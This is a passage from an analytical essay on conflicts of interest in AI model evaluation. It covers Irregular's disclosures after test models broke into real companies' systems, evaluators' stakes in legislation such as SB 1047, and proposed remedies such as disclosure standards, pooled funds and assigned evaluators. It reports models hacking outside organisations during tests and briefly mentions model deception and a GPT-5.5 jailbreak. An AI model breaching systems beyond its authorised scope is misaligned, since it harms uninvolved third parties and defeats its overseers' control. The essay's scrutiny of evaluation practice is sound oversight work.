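Lahav sounded more impressed by the models elsewhere. He told the *New York Times*, in an article that The Indian Express republished, that they had compounded Irregular's error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, and he wrote in August that "the AI models are getting really good". Both descriptions suit Irregular, since unsophisticated attacks make its mistake look less serious and powerful models make its services look more necessary. Both can also be true, because a capable model may use an easy method when one is available.

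In the same article, Andrew Schoka, chief executive of the start-up Hardshell, which also sells AI security, gave a much more alarming description. He said that hacks like these were normally the work of state-backed attackers with "months of planning", which is hard to reconcile with guessed passwords. By contrast, experts who spoke to CNBC thought the coverage was a bit too dramatic, because the models had been following instructions to look for weaknesses. They also said that monitoring could have revealed the internet connection in time to stop the tests.

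### One fault or several incidents?

Irregular wrote that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because the issue came from a single evaluation scenario. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. In September, Lahav described the cause as one configuration error in an operating environment that ran "across multiple settings". His description is closer to Anthropic's account than Irregular's earlier one was.

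A single cause can produce several incidents. Irregular had one wrong setting to fix, but for the companies whose systems the models entered, each intrusion was a separate event with its own damage to investigate.

Irregular also said that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it did not publish the number of incidents or simulations. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500. But that total includes every run Anthropic reviewed in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic did not say how often it ran the scenario with the duplicated name. If it ran that scenario 400 times, for example, Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in 1% of those runs. The overall rate helps to explain why nobody noticed, but it doesn't show how likely the faulty scenario was to cause a break-in.

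### What Irregular did not disclose about Google

Martin asked Irregular in early August whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details". Irregular later told Axios that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July, so it already knew about Google when it declined to answer.

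Confidentiality may explain the refusal to answer, which kept the client's secret without a lie. There are so few frontier labs that even admitting one more client was affected could have identified Google.

The post-mortem is harder to defend. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment until five weeks later. Irregular may have meant only the customers that intended to comment. Readers in August would still have concluded that they had the full list of relevant customers.

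### Criticism and replies

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found "a lot of marketing spin" in Irregular's post-mortem. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, he objected that Irregular had given three different explanations for the duplicated name. It blamed human oversight, then wrote that the real domain was not widely known, then warned that new domains appear all the time. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking its fictional names would directly address only the last explanation.

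Woodward also criticised the statement that Irregular had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. The statement is probably true, but the labs were the customers, and the models had broken into other organisations. He added that an outside reader could not test anything in the post, which gave no dates and did not name anyone responsible for the repairs. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was puzzled that Irregular presented log monitoring as an unsolved problem, since monitoring is essentially part of the job.

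The Record slightly overstated its criticism of the post. It reported that the post contained no new information and did not say whether Irregular had notified the affected third parties. Irregular did write that it had made sure they were notified, and it added some details, including that the main scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data. Irregular also disclosed that it usually had only 48 to 72 hours for its evaluations, which is relevant to the cause of the failures because Lahav later blamed human error and time pressure.

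Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about the post, but its executives spoke to other outlets. Nevo admitted in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that the company had more work to do. Irregular had disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do during tests, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised a white paper on safe cyber evaluations.

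In November, Lahav said the problem "was solved during the same day where everything happened". He can only have meant the day Irregular learned of the fault, since the earliest break-ins happened in April. According to Bloomberg, he had disclosed few technical details by November, and the 11,000-word essay he published in August did not address them.

AISI gave a fuller account of its own incident that summer. It named the models, counted their actions, gave detection times and committed to an independent review. It had no paying clients to protect, but it also found that its incident had caused no harm, which made it easier to be candid. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of commercial incentives.

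### Does this resemble the reporting of ordinary findings?

The Irregular case shows how a commercial evaluator's duties to its clients can make a report on its own failure later and less detailed. Irregular published after three of its clients had spoken publicly, did not mention a fourth, and gave no count that outsiders could check. The public learned most of the details from Anthropic and learned about Google from journalists.

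Irregular's reassuring wording about the test failures is poor evidence of whether evaluators slant the results they publish about models. Irregular was defending itself against blame and possible legal claims, and almost any organisation would choose reassuring words in that position. The labs did so too, although they don't sell evaluations. When Irregular tests a model, it normally reports on somebody else's product, and its post about agents hacking the systems they work in was far more alarming than its account of the failures.

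In November, Lahav put the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade at "very close to zero", although his company sells protection against dangerous AI. This counts against the idea that such companies always encourage fear. But he was also explaining break-ins that had added to public alarm about AI, so he had a reason to calm people.

### Clients, contracts and inquiries

Irregular does not seem to have lost clients. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with it, and Nevo told Globes that no client had left and that relationships had grown stronger. By late September the company was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, though the round was not final.

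Irregular's clients promised to supervise such tests more closely. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on a test's scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping conditions, and how evaluators should report incidents. Anthropic promised more rigorous checks of its vendors. It was also talking to METR about an outside review of its incidents, in which METR would see all the transcripts. Irregular's post-mortem did not mention an outside reviewer.

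Politicians directed their questions mainly at the labs. In August, Representative Greg Casar and 18 other House Democrats called for the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify, as Orlando Advocate's *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify* reported. A Senate subcommittee then opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Its request would also cover the incident at Irregular, because the subcommittee asked OpenAI about every incident in which its agents had compromised outside systems, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

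In September, three House Democrats asked the heads of five AI companies for a complete list of such incidents by 2 October, Cumhuriyet reported in *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*. In December, House Democrats were still planning to investigate AI companies, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

### Tracing past runs

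A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes a more specific remedy, which is for evaluators to keep a dated record of every run so that they can work out which past runs a newly discovered fault affected. Each record would include the software version, the internet settings, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and where to find the remaining evidence.

Contracts would then require an evaluator to tell a client about a serious fault in any environment that the client's tests had used, even if the fault was found during another client's test. They would also give the client the right to ask the evaluator to check all the client's past runs against the faulty configuration.

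Irregular did some of this without such a clause. It notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and it says it told the other labs by the end of July. But its audit was still unfinished in mid-August, and better records might have shortened it. Smaller clients would probably benefit most, since they have less power than a frontier lab to demand answers.

The proposal would do less for the public, because the evaluator would owe the information only to its clients. Google knew about its three break-ins for about seven weeks before confirming them. Good records would have let Irregular give Google a more precise account, but Google could still have kept it private.

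## Do evaluators gain from the laws that their findings support?

An evaluator that shows a model can do something dangerous gives lawmakers a reason to require testing, and a testing law gives evaluators more work. Opponents of AI regulation therefore suspect that alarming findings help create a market for testing. Some of that market already exists in Europe, where the European Commission enforces the AI Act and pays SecureBio and METR to help assess the risks of advanced models.

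### Gray Swan and SB 1047

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that wrote the Virology Capabilities Test with SecureBio. In 2024 its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most expensive AI models and require outside audits. Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, named Hendrycks as one of the bill's chief backers and noted that he was also safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's lab. He testified for the bill on 2 July. Two weeks later Gray Swan launched publicly, and its website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

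Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, argued that week that Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped to create. It claimed that the Action Fund had effectively written the bill. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, had said that the group gave technical advice, while State Senator Scott Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits were the kind that an accounting firm such as PwC performs. The auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it did, not whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits and that he was not involved in any effort to do so. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor needs data to check, and that developers could use Shade, Gray Swan's testing tool, to produce it.

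That answer is partly convincing, because a company can profit from an audit requirement without auditing anyone. But SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The few companies that build such models had other reasons to buy security testing, so the bill might have added little to Gray Swan's sales.

On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". The company took no position on SB 1047 and said that it was not a compliance auditor and would not become one. Hendrycks has followed a similar rule elsewhere, telling TIME that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that when he became an adviser to Scale AI, which supplies training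 data to AI companies, he joked that the job paid 12 times as much as xAI did.

Giving up the stake removed the financial conflict, though an unpaid adviser may still want a company he co-founded to succeed. He also gave it up after his testimony. Gray Swan had not yet launched on 2 July, so lawmakers probably didn't know that Hendrycks had an interest in an AI testing company unless he mentioned it. His arguments for the bill could still have been right. People who know enough to help write such a bill usually work for a lab or on testing, and lawmakers would get worse advice if they refused to hear from any of them. But lawmakers need to know about a witness's interests to decide how closely to check what he tells them.

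Leicht considers the conflict "ultimately remedied" but thinks it arguably lost the bill a lot of support before then. That is hard to confirm. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August, after Hendrycks had promised to divest. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, but by then investors and technology companies had opposed it for months for other reasons, mainly that it would stifle innovation.

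The dispute was about who had helped write a law. Pirate Wires did not accuse Gray Swan or the Center for AI Safety of exaggerating a test result, so the case shows how an interest can arise but is not evidence that it biased a finding.

Gray Swan now uses regulation to sell its products, offering businesses help to "prepare for AI insurance and regulatory requirements". In May 2026 it raised $40 million, and Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, cited tightening regulation as one reason unsecured AI was becoming more costly to use. Offering this help doesn't break the 2024 promise, since helping a customer prepare for rules isn't auditing it, but it does support the critics' view that stricter rules are good for such a company. Gray Swan's website no longer lists Hendrycks among the company's leaders.

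### How much is one finding worth?

A testing law could be very profitable for evaluators as a group and still give each of them little reason to exaggerate its findings. Suppose the law would bring one evaluator an extra $10 million in profit over several years, and one exaggerated report would raise the law's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected gain from exaggerating is $10,000, so the evaluator should expect to lose money if the exaggeration also raised its chance of losing a $500,000 contract by more than two percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is probably real, because the evaluator would bear the whole cost of being caught while its competitors would profit from the law without taking any risk.

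The calculation changes for someone who helps draft a bill, as Hendrycks's organisation did, because they can affect both its chances of passing and its contents. It would also change for an evaluator if one of their findings dominated the debate.

Companies that published no alarming findings may take much of the new business. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, already advertises automated compliance with California's and New York's laws on advanced AI. Consulting firms have the staff and existing customers for such work, which most specialist evaluators lack.

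Evaluators also lost the provision that would probably have helped them most, a requirement for independent audits. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025. An early version required the audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. If evaluators and their allies were trying to steer the legislation to create work for themselves, they had little success.

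Few evaluators have taken a public position on particular bills. Gray Swan's 2024 declaration of neutrality is the clearest statement, and no major evaluator seems to have campaigned for or against SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. This silence counts against the idea that evaluators are lobbying for their own market, at least openly, but there are other possible explanations. American charities such as METR and Palisade face limits on lobbying, and a company that tests models for labs may not want to argue publicly about how the state should regulate its clients. Evaluators can also influence a law without endorsing it, by advising officials or publishing findings that its supporters quote.

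### The same donors on both sides

A second version of the charge concerns donors. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators get money from the same sources as supposedly independent policy groups that campaign for evaluations. He argues that those groups are in effect lobbying for their sister organisations' funding and jobs.

Grant records support the first part of this. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,535,480 for Apollo Research's start-up costs. It later recommended another $2,178,700 for general support, for a total of about $3.7 million. According to Pirate Wires, it had also given around $10 million to the Center for AI Safety by July 2024. The Center set up a lobbying arm and works closely with it, although these grants went to the Center and not to that arm.

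The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, has similar connections. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists the evaluator FAR.AI alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, a youth group that also backed SB 1047. A listing shows that the fund thought the group could use more donations, not that it had made a grant.

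Opponents of SB 1047 noticed the overlap. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, the chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, answered a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things". EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has directed a lot of money to AI safety. Y Combinator has also backed an evaluator, Andon Labs, so an investor can evidently oppose a safety bill and still fund safety tests.

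Evaluators and campaigners can share a funder without conspiring. A donor who believes AI could cause a catastrophe has reason to pay for both tests that measure the danger and campaigns to reduce it, just as a health charity might fund both research on smoking and campaigns for tobacco taxes. The donor doesn't get the money back when a law passes. The evaluator may benefit, but Apollo has also received money from the Frontier Model Forum's pooled fund, so it can't simply adopt one funder's politics.

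The overlap in donors matters more for how much evidence readers think they have. When a campaign group quotes an evaluator's finding, a lawmaker may take this as two independent warnings. If the same donor funded both organisations because it already agreed with them, the second warning adds less than it seems to. The Center for AI Safety has a closer link than a shared donor, because it helps write tests and also has an arm that lobbies for laws.

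Leicht proposes separating the two roles. Government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would decide what to test and hire evaluators to do it. The evaluators would become ordinary companies with less of a mission. This would answer the complaint about donors, but Gray Swan was already a company when critics attacked it, and a company can want a testing law as much as a charity can. Leicht also accepts that donations paid for tests of long-term dangers that the market would not have funded.

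### Do evaluators side with the labs?

An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, makes almost the opposite accusation in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*. On this view, evaluators are too close to the labs to support the laws that are needed. They rely on labs for models to test, so they have reason to prefer a system in which labs keep building models for them to evaluate.

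When Apollo explained how its work would reduce danger, it assumed that laws would require external audits and require someone to act on worrying results. The ControlAI adviser claims that no such laws exist and that evaluation has drawn money and attention away from the effort to pass them. He also objects that evaluators place the burden of proof on outsiders, who have to show that a particular model is dangerous. He thinks labs should have to prove that their research won't cause human extinction before they continue it.

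As evidence of dependence, he reports that insiders told him they could not publicly oppose the labs without losing access to their models. He also quotes METR's chief executive, who said in an interview that she would not describe METR's work up to then as "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left it with no formal authority to raise the alarm. The insiders are anonymous, but METR itself has disclosed that its access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with labs.

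Some readers who commented on the essay pointed out that relevant laws do exist, including in the European Union, California and New York. Others argued that lawmakers can more easily require a test once it exists. One compared this with American drug regulation, where weaker rules came first and the government did not require proof of both safety and effectiveness until 1962. This comparison shows that testing can lead to strict law, but it doesn't establish that the same will happen with AI.

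The burden of proof also matters less to the choice between testing and regulation than the essay suggests. If labs had to prove that their models were safe, somebody would still have to run and check the tests. But AISI does not claim its tests can establish safety, so a strict requirement for proof would stop development for now, which is close to what the ControlAI adviser wants.

His case is weakest on what evaluators have done. He writes that evaluators sometimes have an incentive to fight alongside labs against regulation, but he gives no example of one opposing a bill. Evaluators have not campaigned for a ban, but this is poor evidence for his claim, since they may doubt that a ban is achievable or want to keep a reputation for neutrality. He also has an interest of his own, because he ends by recommending ControlAI to donors who now fund evaluations.

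The two accusations can be reconciled. An evaluator would benefit more from a law that requires testing but lets development continue than from no law or a ban. Its most profitable finding would be worrying enough to justify more tests but not worrying enough to halt development. Apollo's 2025 conclusion that OpenAI's models sometimes deceived people but probably could not cause a catastrophe fits this description. But an honest evaluator would report the same thing about a deceptive but weak model, so the conclusion is weak evidence about Apollo's motives.

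Pressure to raise alarm need not be financial. One commenter on the essay suggested that it may be more cooperative to selectively share whatever makes people take AI danger seriously, because people who stay complacent will later regret it, but admitted that this was not a solid basis for decisions. An evaluator that followed this suggestion would slant its findings out of conviction, which funding rules would not prevent.

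### Do warnings serve the largest labs?

In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately questioned the motives of AI safety advocates. According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), they alleged that some advocates serve either themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups called the allegations an attempt to intimidate them.

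A related theory is that the labs themselves profit, because expensive safety rules keep out smaller competitors. Critics on the left add that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* quotes Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calling such talk "a play to take all the air out of the room".

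*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (The Markup, 2024) reported that Meta and Google objected to SB 1047 in letters, with Meta telling lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". OpenAI also opposed it, while Musk supported it and Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments. The companies that opposed the bill would probably not have fought it this hard if they had expected it to protect them from competition.

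A lab that opposes costly regulation can still benefit from warnings if they convince people that its models are powerful enough to be dangerous. Such a lab gains most when the warnings cause alarm but don't lead to regulation.

The theory fits SB 53 somewhat better. According to a California State Senate press release, the bill turned voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law to create "a level playing field". This adds little expense for a lab that already does the required work and removes the advantage of a rival that skipped it. But legislators raised the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million. The rivals most likely to bear the cost are therefore other big companies, not the start-ups that the theory says the law would keep out.

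## Which rules would weaken the link between funding and findings?

A rule can reduce what an evaluator gains from slant or make slant easier to detect. In the simple model, the evaluator's best slant is (A − C)/k, where A is the gain from alarm, C is the loss from displeasing the lab, and k is the penalty for being caught. Raising k shrinks slant in either direction, but lowering C can increase slant if A stays the same. For example, if A and C are both 3 and k is 4, the best slant is zero. If a reform cuts C to 1, the best slant becomes +0.5, towards alarm.

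Most of the proposed remedies aim at the labs' influence, and few do much to limit the influence of press attention, donors or the sale of security products.

### Disclosure

The mildest remedy is to keep the funding arrangement and disclose it to readers. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, takes this approach with minimum conditions and a checklist. A lab must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator that tests its model. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares in the evaluator held by the lab's competitors. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, used it as the basis for its own rules on methods, wording and access.

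SecureBio also goes beyond the standard by keeping some test questions entirely private. It checks whether models do worse on these than on the shared questions, which could reveal that a lab had trained on the shared ones. It gives labs only summary scores, so they can't tune a model to particular tasks. Rules like these would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites SecureBio, METR and Transluce as early adopters of AEF-1. SecureBio has already used the standard to give the public useful information by disclosing its shortened test of Astra, but OpenAI had released the model anyway. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, which reduces the incentive to slant it, but the evaluator still depends on the lab as much as before.

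AEF-1's conflict-of-interest questions also have gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that they ask whether anyone on the evaluation works for the lab or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left the lab last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

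Two of Bak-Coleman's examples involve METR. Someone who worked on its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have disclosed more than the question required. In the other case, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his former job.

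AEF-1 also does not explicitly ban control by a competitor. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and in 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire to assess its models. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment. Bak-Coleman adds that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

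Adding one sentence to the standard to set a look-back period would close the employment gap. Bak-Coleman makes the broader claim that the standard disguises "clearly captured evaluations", but he doesn't give enough evidence for it. A missing question means that a tie could go unreported, but it doesn't show that the tie changed a finding.

His most serious objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with future access. Nearly every evaluator of unreleased models hopes to test the next model, so nearly all would have to disclose the same conflict, and the disclosure would not help readers tell them apart.

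Other disclosure rules concern the results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose that labs report what each of their chemical and biological tests covers, how the tester ran it and how the result affected the lab's decisions. A lab that follows STREAM can't publish a score without explaining why it counts as reassuring. The standard covers only chemistry and biology so far, and the labs' 2025 reports fell well short of it.

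Canadian government guidance addresses framing more directly. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state which risk they were testing for and whether the test represents a typical user, an expert or someone with malicious intent. A reader could then tell whether a score describes ordinary use or a worst case.

### Limits on ties

A stricter approach forbids some relationships. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors. It also calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard contract terms, so that a lab can't shop around for a favourable auditor. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would gain work from an audit system but also be bound by its restrictions.

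The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an audit can establish:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the lab provides | The best of current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on the lab's statements | A near-term goal for the leading labs |
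| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the lab has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

These levels limit how much an evaluator can slant its findings towards reassurance, because "we found no serious problem" means much less at AAL-1 than at AAL-4. They do little to stop an evaluator from exaggerating a real finding.

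AI evaluation could adopt two further limits from financial auditing. One is on material revenue, a share of income large enough to affect an auditor's judgement. Under international ethics rules for accountants, a listed client that provides more than 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A similar rule for AI evaluation would require Irregular and Apollo to calculate how much of their income comes from each lab, which neither has published.

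The other limit is on non-audit services, meaning anything else the auditor sells to the same client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. American law has since barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

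### Accenture inside Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement to embed Accenture's evaluators shows how these limits would work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

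Accenture would easily pass a test of material revenue. Even if it received Anthropic's entire $1 billion, the average of $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

A ban on evaluators providing other services would rule out Accenture. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, its AI model. In March 2026 Accenture launched Cyber.AI, a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture expected its work with key partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double in the coming year. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore cost Accenture sales.

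The deal also conflicts with the Forum's letter, which appeared the same day. Its signatories want embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the lab.

Faculty, the AI company that Accenture bought, will lead the work. The revenue and services limits have different effects depending on whether they apply to Faculty or to the whole group. Anthropic's money is trivial for Accenture but could be a large share of Faculty's income. The consulting and software business belongs mostly to Accenture, so a services limit applied only to Faculty might not cover it. A sound rule would apply the revenue limit to the unit that does the evaluation and the services limit to the whole group.

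Faculty's specialists may still do good work, and Accenture could separate them from its sales staff. But Accenture would still control Faculty's budget and managers' careers.

Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem, saying that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the Accenture deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators. It was in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. Critics including David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have questioned METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

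OpenAI made a different trade-off in November 2026, when it chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors. None of them has a business with OpenAI like Accenture's with Anthropic, but their access is narrow. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The prospect of a takeover can influence a company much as the prospect of a job can influence an employee, but AEF-1's question about employment would not cover it.

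Anthropic has promised broad access to an evaluator with a large commercial conflict, while OpenAI has given narrow access to evaluators with smaller conflicts. OpenAI's arrangement gives readers more reason to trust what its evaluators write about the questions they are allowed to study. Anthropic's could reveal more if the access is as broad as promised.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose barring labs from paying their assessors directly. Labs would instead contribute to an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them after a fixed period with one company, and give them a protected way to report interference.

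One proposal is for each lab to contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. With a formula, unlike yearly negotiations, a lab can't reduce its payment after an unwelcome report without openly breaking the rule.

Anthropic's planned investment under the Accenture agreement averages at least $200 million a year, four times the top of the fund's range. The fund could probably pay for regular tests of major models, but not for large teams inside every lab.

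No lab has adopted the plan, though Anthropic's stated preference for pooled money is close to it. The Frontier Model Forum's existing AI Safety Fund is a partial precedent, but it mainly gives research grants. Koivula and Tlaie want the Forum to provide the new fund's first money. That would be practical, but the labs' own industry body would help design the system that checks them.

A voluntary fund could fail if one large lab refused to pay. It could also fail less visibly if its managers avoided assessors who might drive contributors away. Labs would also still control access to their models.

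Even with the fund, press coverage and product sales would still push assessors towards alarm. The fund could add to that pressure if it gave more money to whichever danger seemed most urgent. Fixed terms and payment for repeating other people's tests would reduce this risk, because assessors could then earn a living without finding anything new.

### Someone else chooses the evaluator

An evaluator has less reason to please a lab that can't hire it again. In their 2022 study of audits in other fields, Raji and colleagues proposed an oversight board for AI audits. Such a board, or a regulator, could assign an evaluator to each lab. In the Gujarat trial, assigning auditors was part of a package of changes that made them more honest.

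Randomly assigning evaluators to labs is a stronger remedy than pooled funding alone, because a lab that chooses its evaluator can reward leniency even when somebody else pays. Random assignment would also make findings easier to compare, because labs could no longer choose only evaluators who word their findings mildly.

No jurisdiction seems to assign evaluators to frontier labs in this way. Brundage and colleagues propose some parts of such a system, including an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. That body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would discourage auditors from slanting findings in either direction, as long as it punished exaggeration as readily as leniency.

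Assigning evaluators to labs could fail if the lab still set the terms of access. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the access an evaluator receives "ends up shaping the entire methodology". A regulator that assigned SecureBio to a lab but couldn't guarantee it 20 business days of access would solve only part of the problem. The board could also become too close to the industry, particularly if it recruited its experts from labs and expected them to go back.

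### Public evaluators

Having governments run the tests themselves would most completely separate testing from lab money. AISI and CAISI already do this without taking fees from the labs or selling a product.

But public funding, which makes AISI financially independent of OpenAI, gives it no power over when OpenAI releases a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final version before release, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait.

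A foreign government could also cut off a public evaluator's access to unreleased models, whatever the evaluator's own government wanted. The Trump administration blocked American labs from giving AISI early access to their models and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

A government may also want an evaluation to reach a particular result. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. It also reports that the government had no defined standard for deciding when a model was safe. If officials can stop a release without published criteria, a public evaluator's wording can matter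 a great deal, and ministers may want it to support a decision they have already made. A legal duty to publish results on a fixed schedule would make interference with the evaluator's findings easier to see.

### What current rules require

None of the rules that apply to frontier labs takes the choice of evaluator away from them.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. The AI Act requires labs to evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Labs that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the lab searched early and found nobody suitable.

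Under the code, the lab appoints the evaluator. The code does not create separate funding for evaluations, but its definition of independence excludes evaluators that depend financially on the lab. The lab reports to the European AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. How much the code weakens the link between funding and findings therefore depends on which evaluators count as qualified and independent. The AI Office held a workshop on that question and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

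The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. NPR reported that the companies pledged to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but the pledge has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have and whom they would report to. So far the labs have settled these questions themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI selected four assessors and presented them as support for its commitments under the accord.

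American legislators have proposed more rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans in its explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Two California bills show how much these proposals can differ in their effects on incentives.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private organisations that certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but developers who obtained it would gain a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Developers would also choose which approved organisation to approach. That could repeat the problem with credit ratings, because a certificate would be worth a lot of money in court and developers could look for the most lenient certifier. The risk would depend largely on how readily the attorney general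 withdrew approval from lenient certifiers.

AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would create a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by registered auditors. This would make an auditor's bad record easier to find, and so make slanting findings riskier, but it would not change who hires and pays the auditor.

### Too few people without ties

The strictest rules would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Suppose ten teams can test a model for biological risk. If four do other business with the lab and another two employ someone who left it within the past year, only four remain. If two are busy, the regulator has two to choose from, and the lab can make a good guess about who will test its next model.

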